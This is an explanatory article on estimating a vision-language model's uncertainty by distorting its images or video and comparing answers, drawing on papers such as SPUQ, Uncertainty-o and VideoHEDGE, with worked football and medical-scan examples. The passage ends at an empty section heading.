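# Estimating a multimodal model's uncertainty by distorting its input

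## What is measured when a model's input is distorted?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. One way to estimate how uncertain such a model is about an answer is to ask it the same question several times, each time with a slightly altered copy of the picture (a bit darker, say, or with added noise), and see how much the answers differ. In its simplest form, the method needs neither a reference answer nor access to the model's internals, so it can be used on questions nobody has answered yet and on commercial models that outsiders reach only through an interface.

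Suppose a model is given a five-second clip of a football match and asked "What key event occurs?". Its answer to the original clip, called the clean answer, is "corner kick". The model is then asked the same question about ten copies of the clip, each a little brighter or darker than the original and with some added noise. The outcome is stable if all ten answers are "corner kick", and unstable if, for example, five are "corner kick", three are "free kick" and two are "no event". A user who saw only the clean answer couldn't tell which of these had happened.

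The case is invented, but its set-up follows *VideoHEDGE* by Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues (2026), who used football clips of three to six seconds and event labels such as goal, penalty, corner kick, foul and "no event". For each altered copy, they randomly shifted brightness by up to 0.2 in either direction, scaled contrast by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, made much smaller changes to saturation and hue, and added noise across space and time. They intended these changes to degrade the visual evidence without changing the event.

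A hallucination is an answer that the image or video does not support, but experiments usually use a narrower definition. Gautam and colleagues gave a separate language model the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, but not the clip, and had it decide whether the two answers described the same event. For example, "header leading to goal" would match "goal", but "saved shot" would not. In such results, "hallucination" therefore means disagreement with the reference label. This is mostly the same as being unsupported by the image or video, but a correct answer would count as a hallucination if the label were wrong.

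A stable answer can still be wrong. If a clip shows a free kick taken close to the corner flag, and the model misreads it the same way in all ten distorted versions, it will give the same wrong answer each time.

One reason to distort a model's input is that the model's own confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. A language model builds its answer from likely next words, and a wrong answer comes out as grammatical and specific as a right one. The probabilities behind the words can also mislead. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, in which case the network puts most of its probability on "cat" instead of splitting it evenly. Asking the model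 how confident it is does not help much either. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) reports severe over-confidence when vision-language models score their own answers. Even with a prompt about hallucination, the models usually rated their answers as absolutely correct.

### Three sources of variation

Answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the picture, the most basic being random sampling. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature. If the model gives "corner" 80% and "free" 20% at $T=1$, the split becomes roughly 94 to 6 at $T=0.5$ and 67 to 33 at $T=2$. When $T$ is near zero, the model almost always picks the top candidate. At a high temperature, asking about the same undistorted clip ten times could easily produce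 a few answers of "free kick".

Sampling can miss a model's uncertainty, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate in *SPUQ* with the text-only question of whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, so drawing more samples mostly returns more "No" and the model looks sure of itself. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the wording of the question as well. Of four paraphrases, two got "No" and two got "Yes", all with likelihoods between 83% and 97%. Each answer looked confident on its own, so the uncertainty was visible only when the answers were compared.

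Their method, SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification), turns this into a procedure. It produces $k$ altered inputs, either by paraphrasing the question, by adding near-meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, or by swapping the system message that tells the model what role to play; it can change the temperature too. It then collects the answers and computes a confidence score

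$$c=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where $s(y_0,y_i)$ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to altered input $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the altered question and the original one. A clumsy paraphrase that drifts away from the question therefore counts for less. With exact matching and equal weights, the Jay-Z answer gets a confidence of 0.50. The same formula would give the stable football clip 1 and the unstable one 0.5.

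The remaining source of variation, distorting the image or video, is specific to vision-language models. It changes the evidence but not the question. In practice, few methods vary only one thing. In VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues blur the image and reword the question together, pairing heavy blur with free rewording, so it is impossible to tell which of the two changed the answer. Gautam and colleagues keep the question fixed but sample at a high temperature, which can also change the answer. To control for this, they collect equal numbers of high-temperature answers to the original clip and to distorted copies, along with one low-temperature answer to the original. If the high-temperature answers to the original clip are five corner kicks, three free kicks and two "no events", all of that spread comes from sampling.

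The mixing may not matter much to someone who only wants to flag wrong answers, as long as the flags are accurate, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model depends on what is in the picture.

### Uncertainty in the clip and uncertainty in the model

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input. Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to information lost in recording, through causes such as low resolution or sensor noise. If a football clip starts after the ball has left the player's foot and the corner flag is out of frame, no model could tell a corner kick from a nearby free kick. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, and can come from too few corner kicks in the training data, an unsuitable architecture or a training run that went badly. Better training or a better model can in principle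 reduce it.

Researchers disagree on whether distorting the input measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, treat every image as one of many recordings that the same scene could have produced. They write this as $X=\mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0)+e$, where $X_0$ is a hidden image, $\mathcal{T}_\beta$ is a transformation such as a rotation, $e$ is noise, and $X$ is the image that the network receives. They call the spread of predictions over plausible transformations and noise aleatoric because it comes from how the image was recorded. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they use dropout, comparing predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Gao and colleagues instead use perturbation to measure epistemic uncertainty and sampling to measure aleatoric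 uncertainty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, estimate both kinds from the same answers to perturbed prompts, taking the fluctuation of the answers as aleatoric uncertainty and their entropy as epistemic uncertainty.

Each of these labels has some merit. If any viewer would still recognise the corner kick in all ten copies, a changed answer points to a weakness in the model, and Gao and colleagues' label seems better. If a careful human would already find the original clip borderline, a little noise may change the answer without the model being at fault. The ten answers look the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell which label fits.

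The problem extends beyond this one method. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other even in a toy example. A learner has narrowed things down to two candidate models, one on which an event is certain and one on which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who define it by how much the candidates disagree, but close to its minimum for those who define it by how many candidates are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they carried nearly the same information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes part of the problem to researchers using two words for more than two concepts.

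*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would remove, fails in some cases. The proof constructs an uncertainty that is not aleatoric and that no amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces, although a single observation of a different kind removes it completely. A rough football analogy is deciding whether a retaken corner counts as "corner kick" or "no event" when the league's footage contains no retaken corners. More of that footage would not settle the question, but checking the labelling guide would.

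So it seems safest to read the ten answers as a measure of how sensitive the model's answer is to a particular set of changes. One has to test whether sensitive answers are also more often wrong.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual metric is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

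Let the score be the share of ten distorted-copy answers that depart from the clean answer, and take six clips. The model's clean answers to three of them are wrong, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The other three are right, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in eight of them; the exception is the pair of 0.3 and 0.6. ROC-AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie counts as half, which matters when many clips get ten identical answers and hence the same score of zero.)

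Dividing all six scores by ten changes neither their order nor the ROC-AUC. But anyone who reads the divided scores as chances of error would expect about one answer in twenty to be wrong, when half of them are. The divided scores are badly calibrated. Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the observed frequency, so about 70% of all answers with 70% confidence should be right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between each bucket's mean confidence and its accuracy. A newsroom needs only a good ranking to send the least certain tenth of its match reports to a human editor, but it needs calibration to tell a reader that a given report has a 30% chance of being wrong.

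In Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues report both measures. On twelve benchmarks of image, video, audio and 3D point-cloud understanding, ranking by the model's stated confidence gave ROC-AUCs between 0.46 and 0.54, which is close to chance.

In SPUQ's main result, Gao and colleagues cut calibration error (ECE) by half on average compared with the baselines, across five language models and four question-answering datasets. The reductions ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On a summarisation task with GPT-3, plain sampling had an ECE of 0.393 and SPUQ had one of 0.214. A halved ECE does not by itself show that a method is good at picking out wrong answers. When a model is consistently over-confident, anything that scatters its answers will bring confidence down towards accuracy, even if it scatters right and wrong answers alike. Gao and colleagues found that raising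 the temperature, which scatters the answers more, also tends to lower ECE, and they chose SPUQ's settings by their ECE on a development set of 30 questions. But this effect can't explain the whole result, since they also report that confidence correlates better with accuracy as the number of altered inputs grows, up to about five.

### From augmented scans to video

Distorting inputs to estimate uncertainty predates vision-language models. Researchers had long trained image classifiers on rotated, cropped and flipped copies of images, and by about 2017 they were also averaging predictions over such copies at test time to improve accuracy. In 2018 Ayhan and Berens used the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty for photographs of the retina. Wang and colleagues, who credit them, formalized the method mathematically and applied it pixel by pixel to scans of fetal brains and brain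 tumours. The method suited medicine because, as Gawlikowski and colleagues note, medical images are costly to collect and the field already relied heavily on altered copies. SPUQ extended the approach to text models in March 2024, using paraphrases instead of rotations. In November 2024 Zhang and colleagues combined images and text in VL-Uncertainty. They grouped the answers by meaning before measuring their spread, which is necessary for free-form answers but not for class labels. Uncertainty-o extended the method in 2025 to five kinds of input: text, images, video, audio and point clouds. VideoHEDGE followed in January 2026 with a closer study of football video, where its best scores separated wrong answers from right ones moderately well, with ROC-AUCs below 0.7.

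## Why would a stable answer be more likely to be right?

The usual argument for trusting stable answers is based on a picture's distance from a decision boundary. Consider a classifier with only two answers, "corner kick" and "free kick". It receives each picture as a list of pixel values, so a picture is a point in a space with one dimension per value. The decision boundary divides this space into a side where the classifier answers "corner kick" and a side where it answers "free kick". Suppose a picture lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, and the boundary is roughly flat nearby.

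Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. Most of this noise pushes the picture parallel to the boundary, which changes nothing. Only the component that points across the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is $s$ however many pixels there are. The answer flips if this component carries the picture more than $d$ towards the boundary, which happens with probability

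$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi(-d/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With $s=0.5$, a picture at $d=1$ flips with probability $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, and a picture at $d=0.25$ flips with probability $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%. Stronger noise would raise both probabilities. In ten noisy copies, we would expect close to zero flips for the distant picture and about three for the near one. The chance that all ten copies keep the original answer is 79% for the distant picture and 2.5% for the near one, so ten copies are enough to separate the two cases fairly well.

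Noise can change a picture a lot while moving it only slightly towards or away from the classifier's boundary. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, and noise with $s=0.5$ moves it a total distance of about 194, but typically only about 0.5 towards or away from the boundary. If the boundary curves around the picture, sideways movement can cross it too, and the formula then gives too low a flip rate. The formula also doesn't cover a change such as brightening, which moves the picture in one particular direction. An answer that survives brightening shows only that no boundary is close in that direction.

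For a vision-language model, the boundary also depends on the question. The same clip can be close to a boundary for "What key event occurs?" and very far from one for "Which sport is this?"

### Do errors gather near the boundary?

A low flip rate is evidence that the boundary is far away. Because this calculation doesn't use the correct answer, a low flip rate is evidence that the model's answer is right only if we also assume that wrong answers tend to lie close to the boundary.

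One reason a stable answer would be more likely to be right is that the two kinds of picture may overlap. Suppose that corner kicks and free kicks are equally common and that, measured across the boundary, they are normally distributed around $+1$ and $-1$, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible boundary is at 0. A picture at distance $d$ from it shows the event from the other side with probability $1/(1+e^{2d})$, which is 38% at $d=0.25$ and 12% at $d=1$. Stable answers are therefore right more often. The flip rates of 31% and 2.3% put the two pictures in the correct order, but they are not error rates, and reading the 2.3% as a chance of error would understate that chance by a factor of five.

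Errors also gather near the boundary if the model has put it in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the events don't overlap and the correct dividing line is at 0, but the model has learned a boundary at 0.3. It misreads only the pictures between 0 and 0.3, which all lie within 0.3 of its boundary, so each wrong answer flips in at least 27% of noisy copies. If the pictures are spread evenly between $-3$ and $3$, ranking them by their exact flip rates gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.97. The score is below 1 because the answers for correctly read pictures just above 0.3 flip as often as those for misread pictures just below it.

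Both examples assume the conditions that make them work. A model that has learned to call every kick near the corner flag a corner kick may get some free kicks wrong in a way that noise of this size almost never reveals, because the answer rarely changes. How often real models make such errors has to be measured.

### Test-time augmentation

The older form of the method, used for image classifiers and medical scans, is called test-time augmentation. It combines the outputs for the transformed copies into a single prediction and takes their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, describe this as a "data-centric ensemble". An ordinary ensemble uses several separately trained networks, which takes a lot of computation, whereas this method gives one network several versions of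 the data. They explicitly present their justification as an intuition that combining different perspectives on the same sample should improve the estimate of confidence.

Wang and colleagues derived the procedure from their model of a scan as a transformed and noisy version of a hidden image. If the transformation and the noise were known, one could undo them, run the network on the hidden image and apply the transformation again to the output. Since they are unknown, Wang and colleagues draw them at random from a plausible range. On the $n$-th draw the output is

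$$y_n=\mathcal{T}_{\beta_n}\!\big(f(\theta,\mathcal{T}_{\beta_n}^{-1}(X-e_n))\big),$$

where $X$ is the scan, $f$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{T}_{\beta_n}$ is the transformation and $e_n$ is the noise. Applying the transformation again at the end returns each pixel to its original position, so that the labels from different draws can be compared.

A pixel's final label is the one that most draws agree on. Its uncertainty is the entropy $-\sum_m \hat p_m\ln\hat p_m$, where $\hat p_m$ is the share of draws with label $m$. With 20 draws, a pixel labelled "brain" every time has an entropy of 0, a split of 15 to 5 gives 0.56, and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two labels.

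Wang and colleagues tested this on fetal brain scans from 16 held-out patients and brain tumour scans from 50 held-out studies. They flipped each image at random, rotated it by any angle, rescaled it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and added slight noise. They compared this with dropout, which varies the network instead of the image.

Dropout mostly marked pixels along the outline of the brain or tumour as uncertain. In several examples where the network had mislabelled a whole region, dropout gave that region low uncertainty, while augmentation marked most of it as uncertain. Across the test images, the error rate rose with uncertainty under both methods. Under dropout it already rose steeply at low uncertainty, so more of the mistakes were confident. The rise under both methods is direct evidence that errors are more common where predictions are unstable, at least for networks that segment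 the same kind of scan they were trained on.

Augmentation also improved the predictions. For U-Net, a standard network, it raised the overlap with the radiologists' outlines on the fetal scans (Dice score, where 100% is perfect) from 91.9% to 92.9%, while dropout left it at 92.0%. Using both together did not significantly improve on augmentation alone.

A gain from averaging doesn't mean that the spread identifies the wrong answers, though. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, derives an identity for numerical predictions and squared error:

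$$\text{error of the average}=\text{average error}-\text{spread}.$$

(The proposition summarizing the result has a plus sign where the derivation gives a minus.) Suppose the true volume of a tumour is 10. If two copies predict 8 and 12, the average squared error is 4 and the spread is 4, so the averaged prediction is exactly right. If both copies predict 14, the spread is 0 and the squared error is 16. The identity therefore allows a wide spread around a correct average and no spread around a wrong one. The spread can serve as a warning only if the average error also tends to be larger where the spread is larger, which is again the premise about where errors lie.

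### Does the spread come from the image or from the model?

Like Wang and colleagues, Ayhan and Berens considered the spread aleatoric, but Hu and colleagues claimed the opposite in 2019. In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) point out that none of the three groups had offered quantitative evidence for its claim, and they try to settle the question with an argument and a test.

Kahl and colleagues consider a network trained on augmented images. Training penalises the network whenever it mislabels a flipped or noisy copy of a training image. If training succeeds completely, the network gives the same output for all augmented copies of a given training image. So if its output varies across copies of a new image, that image must differ in some way from the training data. Adding the image to the training set and retraining would make the variation disappear, so they classify this variation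 as epistemic.

This applies to only one part of the total uncertainty. With $Y$ for the answer and $T$ for the randomly chosen augmentation, they write

$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathrm{MI}(Y,T\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[H(Y\mid x,t)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The mutual information, MI, is the part that comes from predictions differing between copies. The last term is the average entropy of the prediction for a single copy, which they treat as aleatoric for familiar kinds of image. If a network gives "corner kick" and "free kick" 50% each on every copy of a picture, the total is 0.69, all of it in the last term. If it gives "corner kick" 100% on half the copies and "free kick" 100% on the other half, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is mutual information.

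Wang and colleagues kept only the winning label from each draw. A single label has no entropy, so the last term is zero and their whole score is mutual information. By Kahl and colleagues' accounting, what Wang and colleagues called aleatoric is therefore entirely epistemic. The original derivation arguably supports this reading. It assumes that the correct class stays the same under every transformation and noise draw (a segmentation moves with the image). A perfect network would then never change its answer, so any change comes from a flaw in the network. The assumption holds within their model, but it can fail in practice if the noise hides the evidence.

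Kahl and colleagues tested how well each part of the uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained one network to segment street scenes from a video game, then gave it photographs of real streets. With scores summed over each image, mutual information from flipped and noisy copies separated the photographs from the game images with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the within-copy entropy. An ensemble of five networks, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, reached 0.90.

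The results on lung scans were less clear. When the unfamiliar scans showed nodules with a different texture, mutual information reached only 0.59 or 0.67, depending on how the pixel scores were combined, although within-copy entropy did no better than chance. When the unfamiliar nodules were malignant, one way of combining the scores gave 0.86 for mutual information and 0.87 for within-copy entropy, so separating the two didn't help. Mutual information also correlated with where radiologists had disagreed about a nodule's outline (0.38 and 0.35 on the familiar scans of the two set-ups), which a purely epistemic measure shouldn't do.

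Kahl and colleagues conclude that test-time augmentation is better suited to epistemic than to aleatoric uncertainty, though they concede that the two can be separated in toy settings but not necessarily in real data. That seems about right. The dispute may matter less to someone who only wants to find wrong answers. On familiar kinds of image, total uncertainty, with the two kinds combined, was consistently better than average at finding poor segmentations, which makes sense because either kind can cause them.

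This argument also doesn't establish that stable answers are right. Even if variation is a sign of unfamiliarity, some unfamiliar images may not produce it. A network that has learned to give the same answer despite flips and noise can also do so for a kind of image it has never seen, and that answer can be wrong every time.

### A proof that leaves out the distortion

Zhang and colleagues try to establish the epistemic reading mathematically in Uncertainty-o. Their introduction presents perturbation as a way to reveal aleatoric uncertainty, but their Proposition 3.2 is about the epistemic kind. It states that the distance between the answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to two perturbed prompts is proportional to the square root of the uncertainty in the model's weights:

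$$D(x)=\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\;\propto\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid x)}.$$

The proof treats the weights $\theta$ as random and draws a separate set, $\theta_i$ or $\theta_j$, independently from the same distribution for each perturbed prompt. It then approximates the difference between the answers with a first-order expansion in the weights, $\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x,\theta)\cdot(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of $(\theta_i-\theta_j)^2$ is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid x)$. If $k$ is the average squared size of the gradient, then $D(x)\approx\sqrt{2k}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid x)}$.

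But the perturbation has dropped out of the proof. Both answers are computed for the same prompt $x$ and only the weights differ, whereas the experiments give several different prompts to one model with fixed weights. Setting $\theta_i=\theta_j$ makes the expression in the proof zero, so it would predict identical answers to all the perturbed prompts. The proof describes how far two models would disagree about one unaltered prompt if their weights were two draws from the range that the training data leave open. Ensembles and dropout estimate something like that, but the proof gives no reason to think that distorting the input does.

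Another difficulty is that the proportionality factor $k$ depends on $x$, so it varies between questions and can change how they rank by estimated uncertainty. Even for an ensemble, a large difference between answers could come from a large gradient instead of uncertain weights.

An expansion that matches the experiments would keep the weights fixed and vary the input. For a model with a single numerical output $f(x)$ and two copies with independent noise of size $s$, it gives

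$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-y_j)^2\big]\approx 2s^2\,\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side contains the strength of the noise and the sensitivity of the output to the input, but not the variance of the weights. Proving the proposition would therefore require showing that models are most sensitive to their input where the training data leave the weights uncertain. Kahl and colleagues try to supply this link by arguing that training on augmented copies should make a network insensitive to its input near familiar images. The proof in Uncertainty-o includes no such argument, so it fails, but the method's measured performance doesn't depend on the proposition.

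### Large models with unknown training

Wang and colleagues trained their own networks, as did Kahl and colleagues, and the changes both groups made at test time were ones they had also used in training. Kimura recommends this practice on theoretical grounds. Someone who queries a commercial vision-language model can't follow the recommendation, because the developer usually doesn't publish which augmentations went into training. Without that information, they can't assume that the model was trained to give the same answer under the changes they make, as the invariance argument requires.

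A model trained on many brightened and darkened pictures may give the same answer at every brightness, even for an event it has never seen. Stability under brightness changes is then only weak evidence that the answer is right. Kimura lists findings from earlier experiments that point in this direction. Averaging over augmented copies improved accuracy only to the extent that the network was not already invariant to the augmentation, and it helped less as the training set grew. Those experiments measured accuracy, not how well errors were detected, but the spread in the model's answers comes from the same lack of invariance, so it may well become a weaker warning of errors too.

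If the training data contained no noise that changes from frame to frame, a clip with such noise is unfamiliar even if it shows an ordinary corner kick, and the model's answers may change on clips that it reads correctly when they are clean. Three changed answers in ten could therefore be alarming for one model or distortion and normal for another. Comparing questions put to the same model under the same distortions avoids most of this problem.

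Splitting the uncertainty as Kahl and colleagues do is also harder with these models. The split requires the probabilities of the answers for each copy, and many interfaces return only text. Asking about each copy several times gives an estimate of these probabilities, but five answers for each of ten copies takes fifty queries.

Testing the model on questions with known answers can partly make up for not knowing how it was trained. Suppose brightness changes flip 20% of the answers that were right on the clean input. That is the background rate for this model and distortion. If the distance argument holds, wrong answers should flip clearly more often. If they also flip 20% of the time, errors are not concentrated near the boundaries that brightness changes can reach, and stability under those changes is no reason to trust the model.

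## Which distortions leave the correct answer unchanged?

A changed answer counts against the model only if the correct answer has stayed the same. If a clip shows a corner kick from the left and a mirrored copy shows it from the right, a model that changes its answer to "From which side?" has read both correctly. A distortion is label-preserving if the correct answer to the question is the same before and after it. Writing $a(x,q)$ for the correct answer to question $q$ about picture $x$, and $t$ for the distortion, the condition is

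$$a(t(x),q)=a(x,q).$$

Whether a distortion is label-preserving depends on the question, and hardly any distortion is label-preserving for every question. Even slightly darkening a picture can fail if the question is whether it was taken at dusk. A distortion can fail by changing the correct answer or by removing too much of the evidence needed to answer.

### The distortions in use

*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) tested three vision-language models with questions about radiology scans and endoscopy pictures of the digestive tract. The distortions include changes of position, changes of colour and added noise. VideoHEDGE, the later football study that the same researchers also worked on, keeps nearly the same colour ranges but leaves out the changes of position.

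| Distortion | HEDGE (images) | VideoHEDGE (video) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 10° either way | none |
| Shift | up to 10% | none |
| Scaling | up to 10% | none |
| Brightness | up to 20% either way | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Contrast | up to 20% either way | factor 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Saturation | up to 5% either way | factor 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Hue | up to 0.02 either way | up to 7.2° either way |
| Noise | Gaussian (standard deviation 0.07) and Poisson (scale 0.014) | FFmpeg noise filter on all frames |

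Gaussian noise has the same typical size everywhere in an image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a standard deviation of 0.07 is about 18 of the usual 255 brightness levels. Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor and is larger in bright areas. Hue is an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0°, orange at 30° and yellow at 60°. A hue change of 0.02 of the full circle is 7.2°, so the two studies appear to use the same range.

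In VideoHEDGE, Gautam and colleagues draw one set of colour values for each distorted copy and apply it to every frame. The only "spatiotemporal" part of the distortion is noise, added with a filter in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The distorted copies keep the original speed and frame order. Separately, as experimental settings, they varied the number of frames from 4 to 30 per clip and the resolution from about 128 × 72 to 656 × 369 pixels. Their explanation of one uncertainty score mentions instability under "fewer frames or lower resolution", which is a little misleading because the distorted copies behind the score are made by changing colour and adding noise.

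These changes very plausibly preserve the correct event label, since a corner kick is still a corner kick when the picture is 20% darker. This is less obvious for VideoHEDGE's other questions, which ask about things like the acting player or the outcome of a shot.

### The same distortion with different questions

VideoHEDGE prompts the model to always identify teams and players by jersey colour, so colour can be part of the answer even when the question doesn't mention it. A red shirt stays red after a hue shift of 7.2°, but a shift of 90° would turn it yellow-green, and a model that correctly named the new colour would be wrong about the original clip. Within the ranges that Gautam and colleagues used, brightness is probably a greater risk than hue. Darkening the picture by 0.2 can make a navy shirt look black or a white one look grey.

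The small rotations and shifts in HEDGE can also change the correct answer. They don't affect whether a shadow lies in the left or the right lung, because the lungs move with the shadow, but they may affect whether a polyp lies in the left or the right half of the picture. If polyps are equally likely to be anywhere across the picture and the shift is drawn evenly from −10% to +10% of the picture's width, the polyp crosses the midline in 5% of copies. These copies have a new correct answer, and the better the model is at locating polyps, the more reliably its answer will change.

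The effect of a shift also depends on how a model prepares its input. Of the three models in HEDGE, LLaVA-Med crops each picture to its central square, MedGemma stretches the whole picture into a square, and Qwen2.5-VL keeps the whole picture in its original proportions. Suppose a picture is 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with a polyp 80% of the way across. LLaVA-Med keeps the middle 600 columns, which run from 12.5% to 87.5% of the width. Shifting the picture 10% to the right moves the polyp to 90%, outside the crop. The other two models still receive the polyp, so the shift removes the evidence only for LLaVA-Med.

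HEDGE and VideoHEDGE don't use mirror images, although flips are standard in the older work on medical scans. Wang and colleagues could flip their network's outlines back to match the original scan, but there is no equally reliable way to undo a flip in a sentence. Swapping "left" and "right" in the answer would correct "a corner from the left" but wrongly change "the player left the pitch". A mirrored medical image can even have a different diagnosis. A healthy person's chest X-ray, when mirrored, shows the heart on the right, as in the rare condition dextrocardia.

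Video can also be distorted in time. Playing a clip faster doesn't change the answer to "What key event occurs?", but it does change the answer to "How fast is the winger running?". Dropping frames can change the answer to "How many passes are there?", and reversing the frames can make a player who is sitting down appear to be standing up.

Gautam and colleagues recommend choosing distortions that suit the domain. That helps, but questions within a domain differ too. It would be safer to choose distortions for each question, using colour changes for questions about position and small rotations or shifts for questions about colour.

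### Which distortions change answers most?

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It applies 49 kinds of distortion to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench (869 questions in the sample) mostly tests whether a model can recognise what is in a picture, while MMMU-Pro (532 questions) requires more reasoning and specialist knowledge. The paper uses 42 of the distortions at three strengths. The other seven, such as mirroring or conversion to greyscale, are either on or off. The main results cover nine models that answered without random sampling, so a changed answer came from the changed picture.

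They counted how often a right answer became wrong. On MMBench, this happened most often when the picture was enlarged sixfold by interpolation (29% to 36% of all questions, depending on the model) or put through strong elastic distortion, which bends it as if it were printed on rubber (26% to 32%). Reducing brightness to a tenth, which makes a picture look almost black to a person, turned right answers wrong on only 3% to 7% of questions, and heavy JPEG compression did so on 1% to 4%. Even the mildest setting of glass blur, which scrambles fine detail, had a larger effect than either, at 8% to 14%.

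Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "spatially fragile". They hypothesize that this is because most vision-language models divide a picture into small patches. Bending or scrambling a picture changes the pattern inside each patch, whereas darkening mostly keeps it. But the conclusion doesn't extend to every geometric distortion. Rotating the picture by 5°, 15° or 30° wasn't among the five most harmful distortions on MMBench for any of the nine models. HEDGE's rotations of up to 10° are therefore probably less disruptive than one would expect from the phrase "spatially fragile".

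Not all of these changed answers are mistakes. Saxena and colleagues scored every distorted picture against the answer for the original, even when they had mirrored the picture or inverted its colours. If a question asks on which side of a table a cup stands, a model that reads the mirrored picture correctly gets no credit. Similarly, inverting the colours turns a red car cyan. This may partly explain why inversion lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on MMBench but by only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. The MMBench category with the largest average drop was image style, and converting a photograph to greyscale or reducing it to a few colours arguably changes its style.

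For uncertainty estimation, what matters is whether a distortion changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Saxena and colleagues didn't design their benchmark to test this, but their counts allow a rough estimate. On the original MMBench pictures, the nine models were right about 88% of the time on average and wrong about 12% of the time. Dividing the published counts of changed answers by these shares gives the following percentages:

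| Distortion (MMBench) | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 42 kinds, mildest setting | 2% | 9% |
| Average of 42 kinds, strongest setting | 7% | 15% |
| Greyscale | 5% | 13% |
| Left-right mirror image | 10% | 16% |
| Upside down | 14% | 17% |
| Inverted colours | 14% | 14% |

The last column understates how often wrong answers changed, because it leaves out those that became a different wrong answer. Under mild distortions, wrong answers therefore changed at least four times as often as right ones. This would be expected if errors lie close to a decision boundary, and the evidence comes from large vision-language models instead of small networks trained for one task. For mirrored, upside-down and inverted pictures, the gap in these counts is small or absent. One likely reason is that these distortions change the correct answer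 to some questions, which makes good answers look unstable. The models may also be unfamiliar with such pictures, and the counts can't separate these two explanations.

The same calculation is less informative for MMMU-Pro. Under mild distortions, 6% of right answers became wrong and 3% of wrong answers became right. But those questions have ten options, so wrong answers that change will usually change to other wrong answers, and these changes aren't counted.

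In Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues compared 24 kinds of distortion on video, audio and 3D point clouds by how well the resulting uncertainty scores detected wrong answers. Distortions that kept the meaning of the input did better on average. Changing a video's playback speed worked well, but cropping the picture worked less well because it led to overestimated uncertainty. For audio, changing the volume was among the better choices. Zhang and colleagues explain that changing the meaning of the input is bound to change the answers, so the meaning has to stay the same for variation in the answers to reflect the model's uncertainty.

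Over-estimation makes the ranking worse only if it raises some scores more than others. In the earlier example of six clips, the ROC-AUC was 8/9. If cropping cuts the ball out of the clip that scored 0.1, which the model originally answered correctly, the model's answers may scatter so much that the clip now scores 0.8. The ROC-AUC then falls to 6/9, although the model hasn't changed.

The result supports the general rule, but the comparison groups distortions only by type, regardless of the question. Changing a video's speed preserves the answer to "What is the man doing?" but not to a question about how long he takes. The advantage of a well-chosen video distortion may also be modest. On MSRVTT-QA, one of the video benchmarks in Uncertainty-o, distorting only the video raised the ROC-AUC from 0.516 to 0.541.

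### When the distortion removes the evidence

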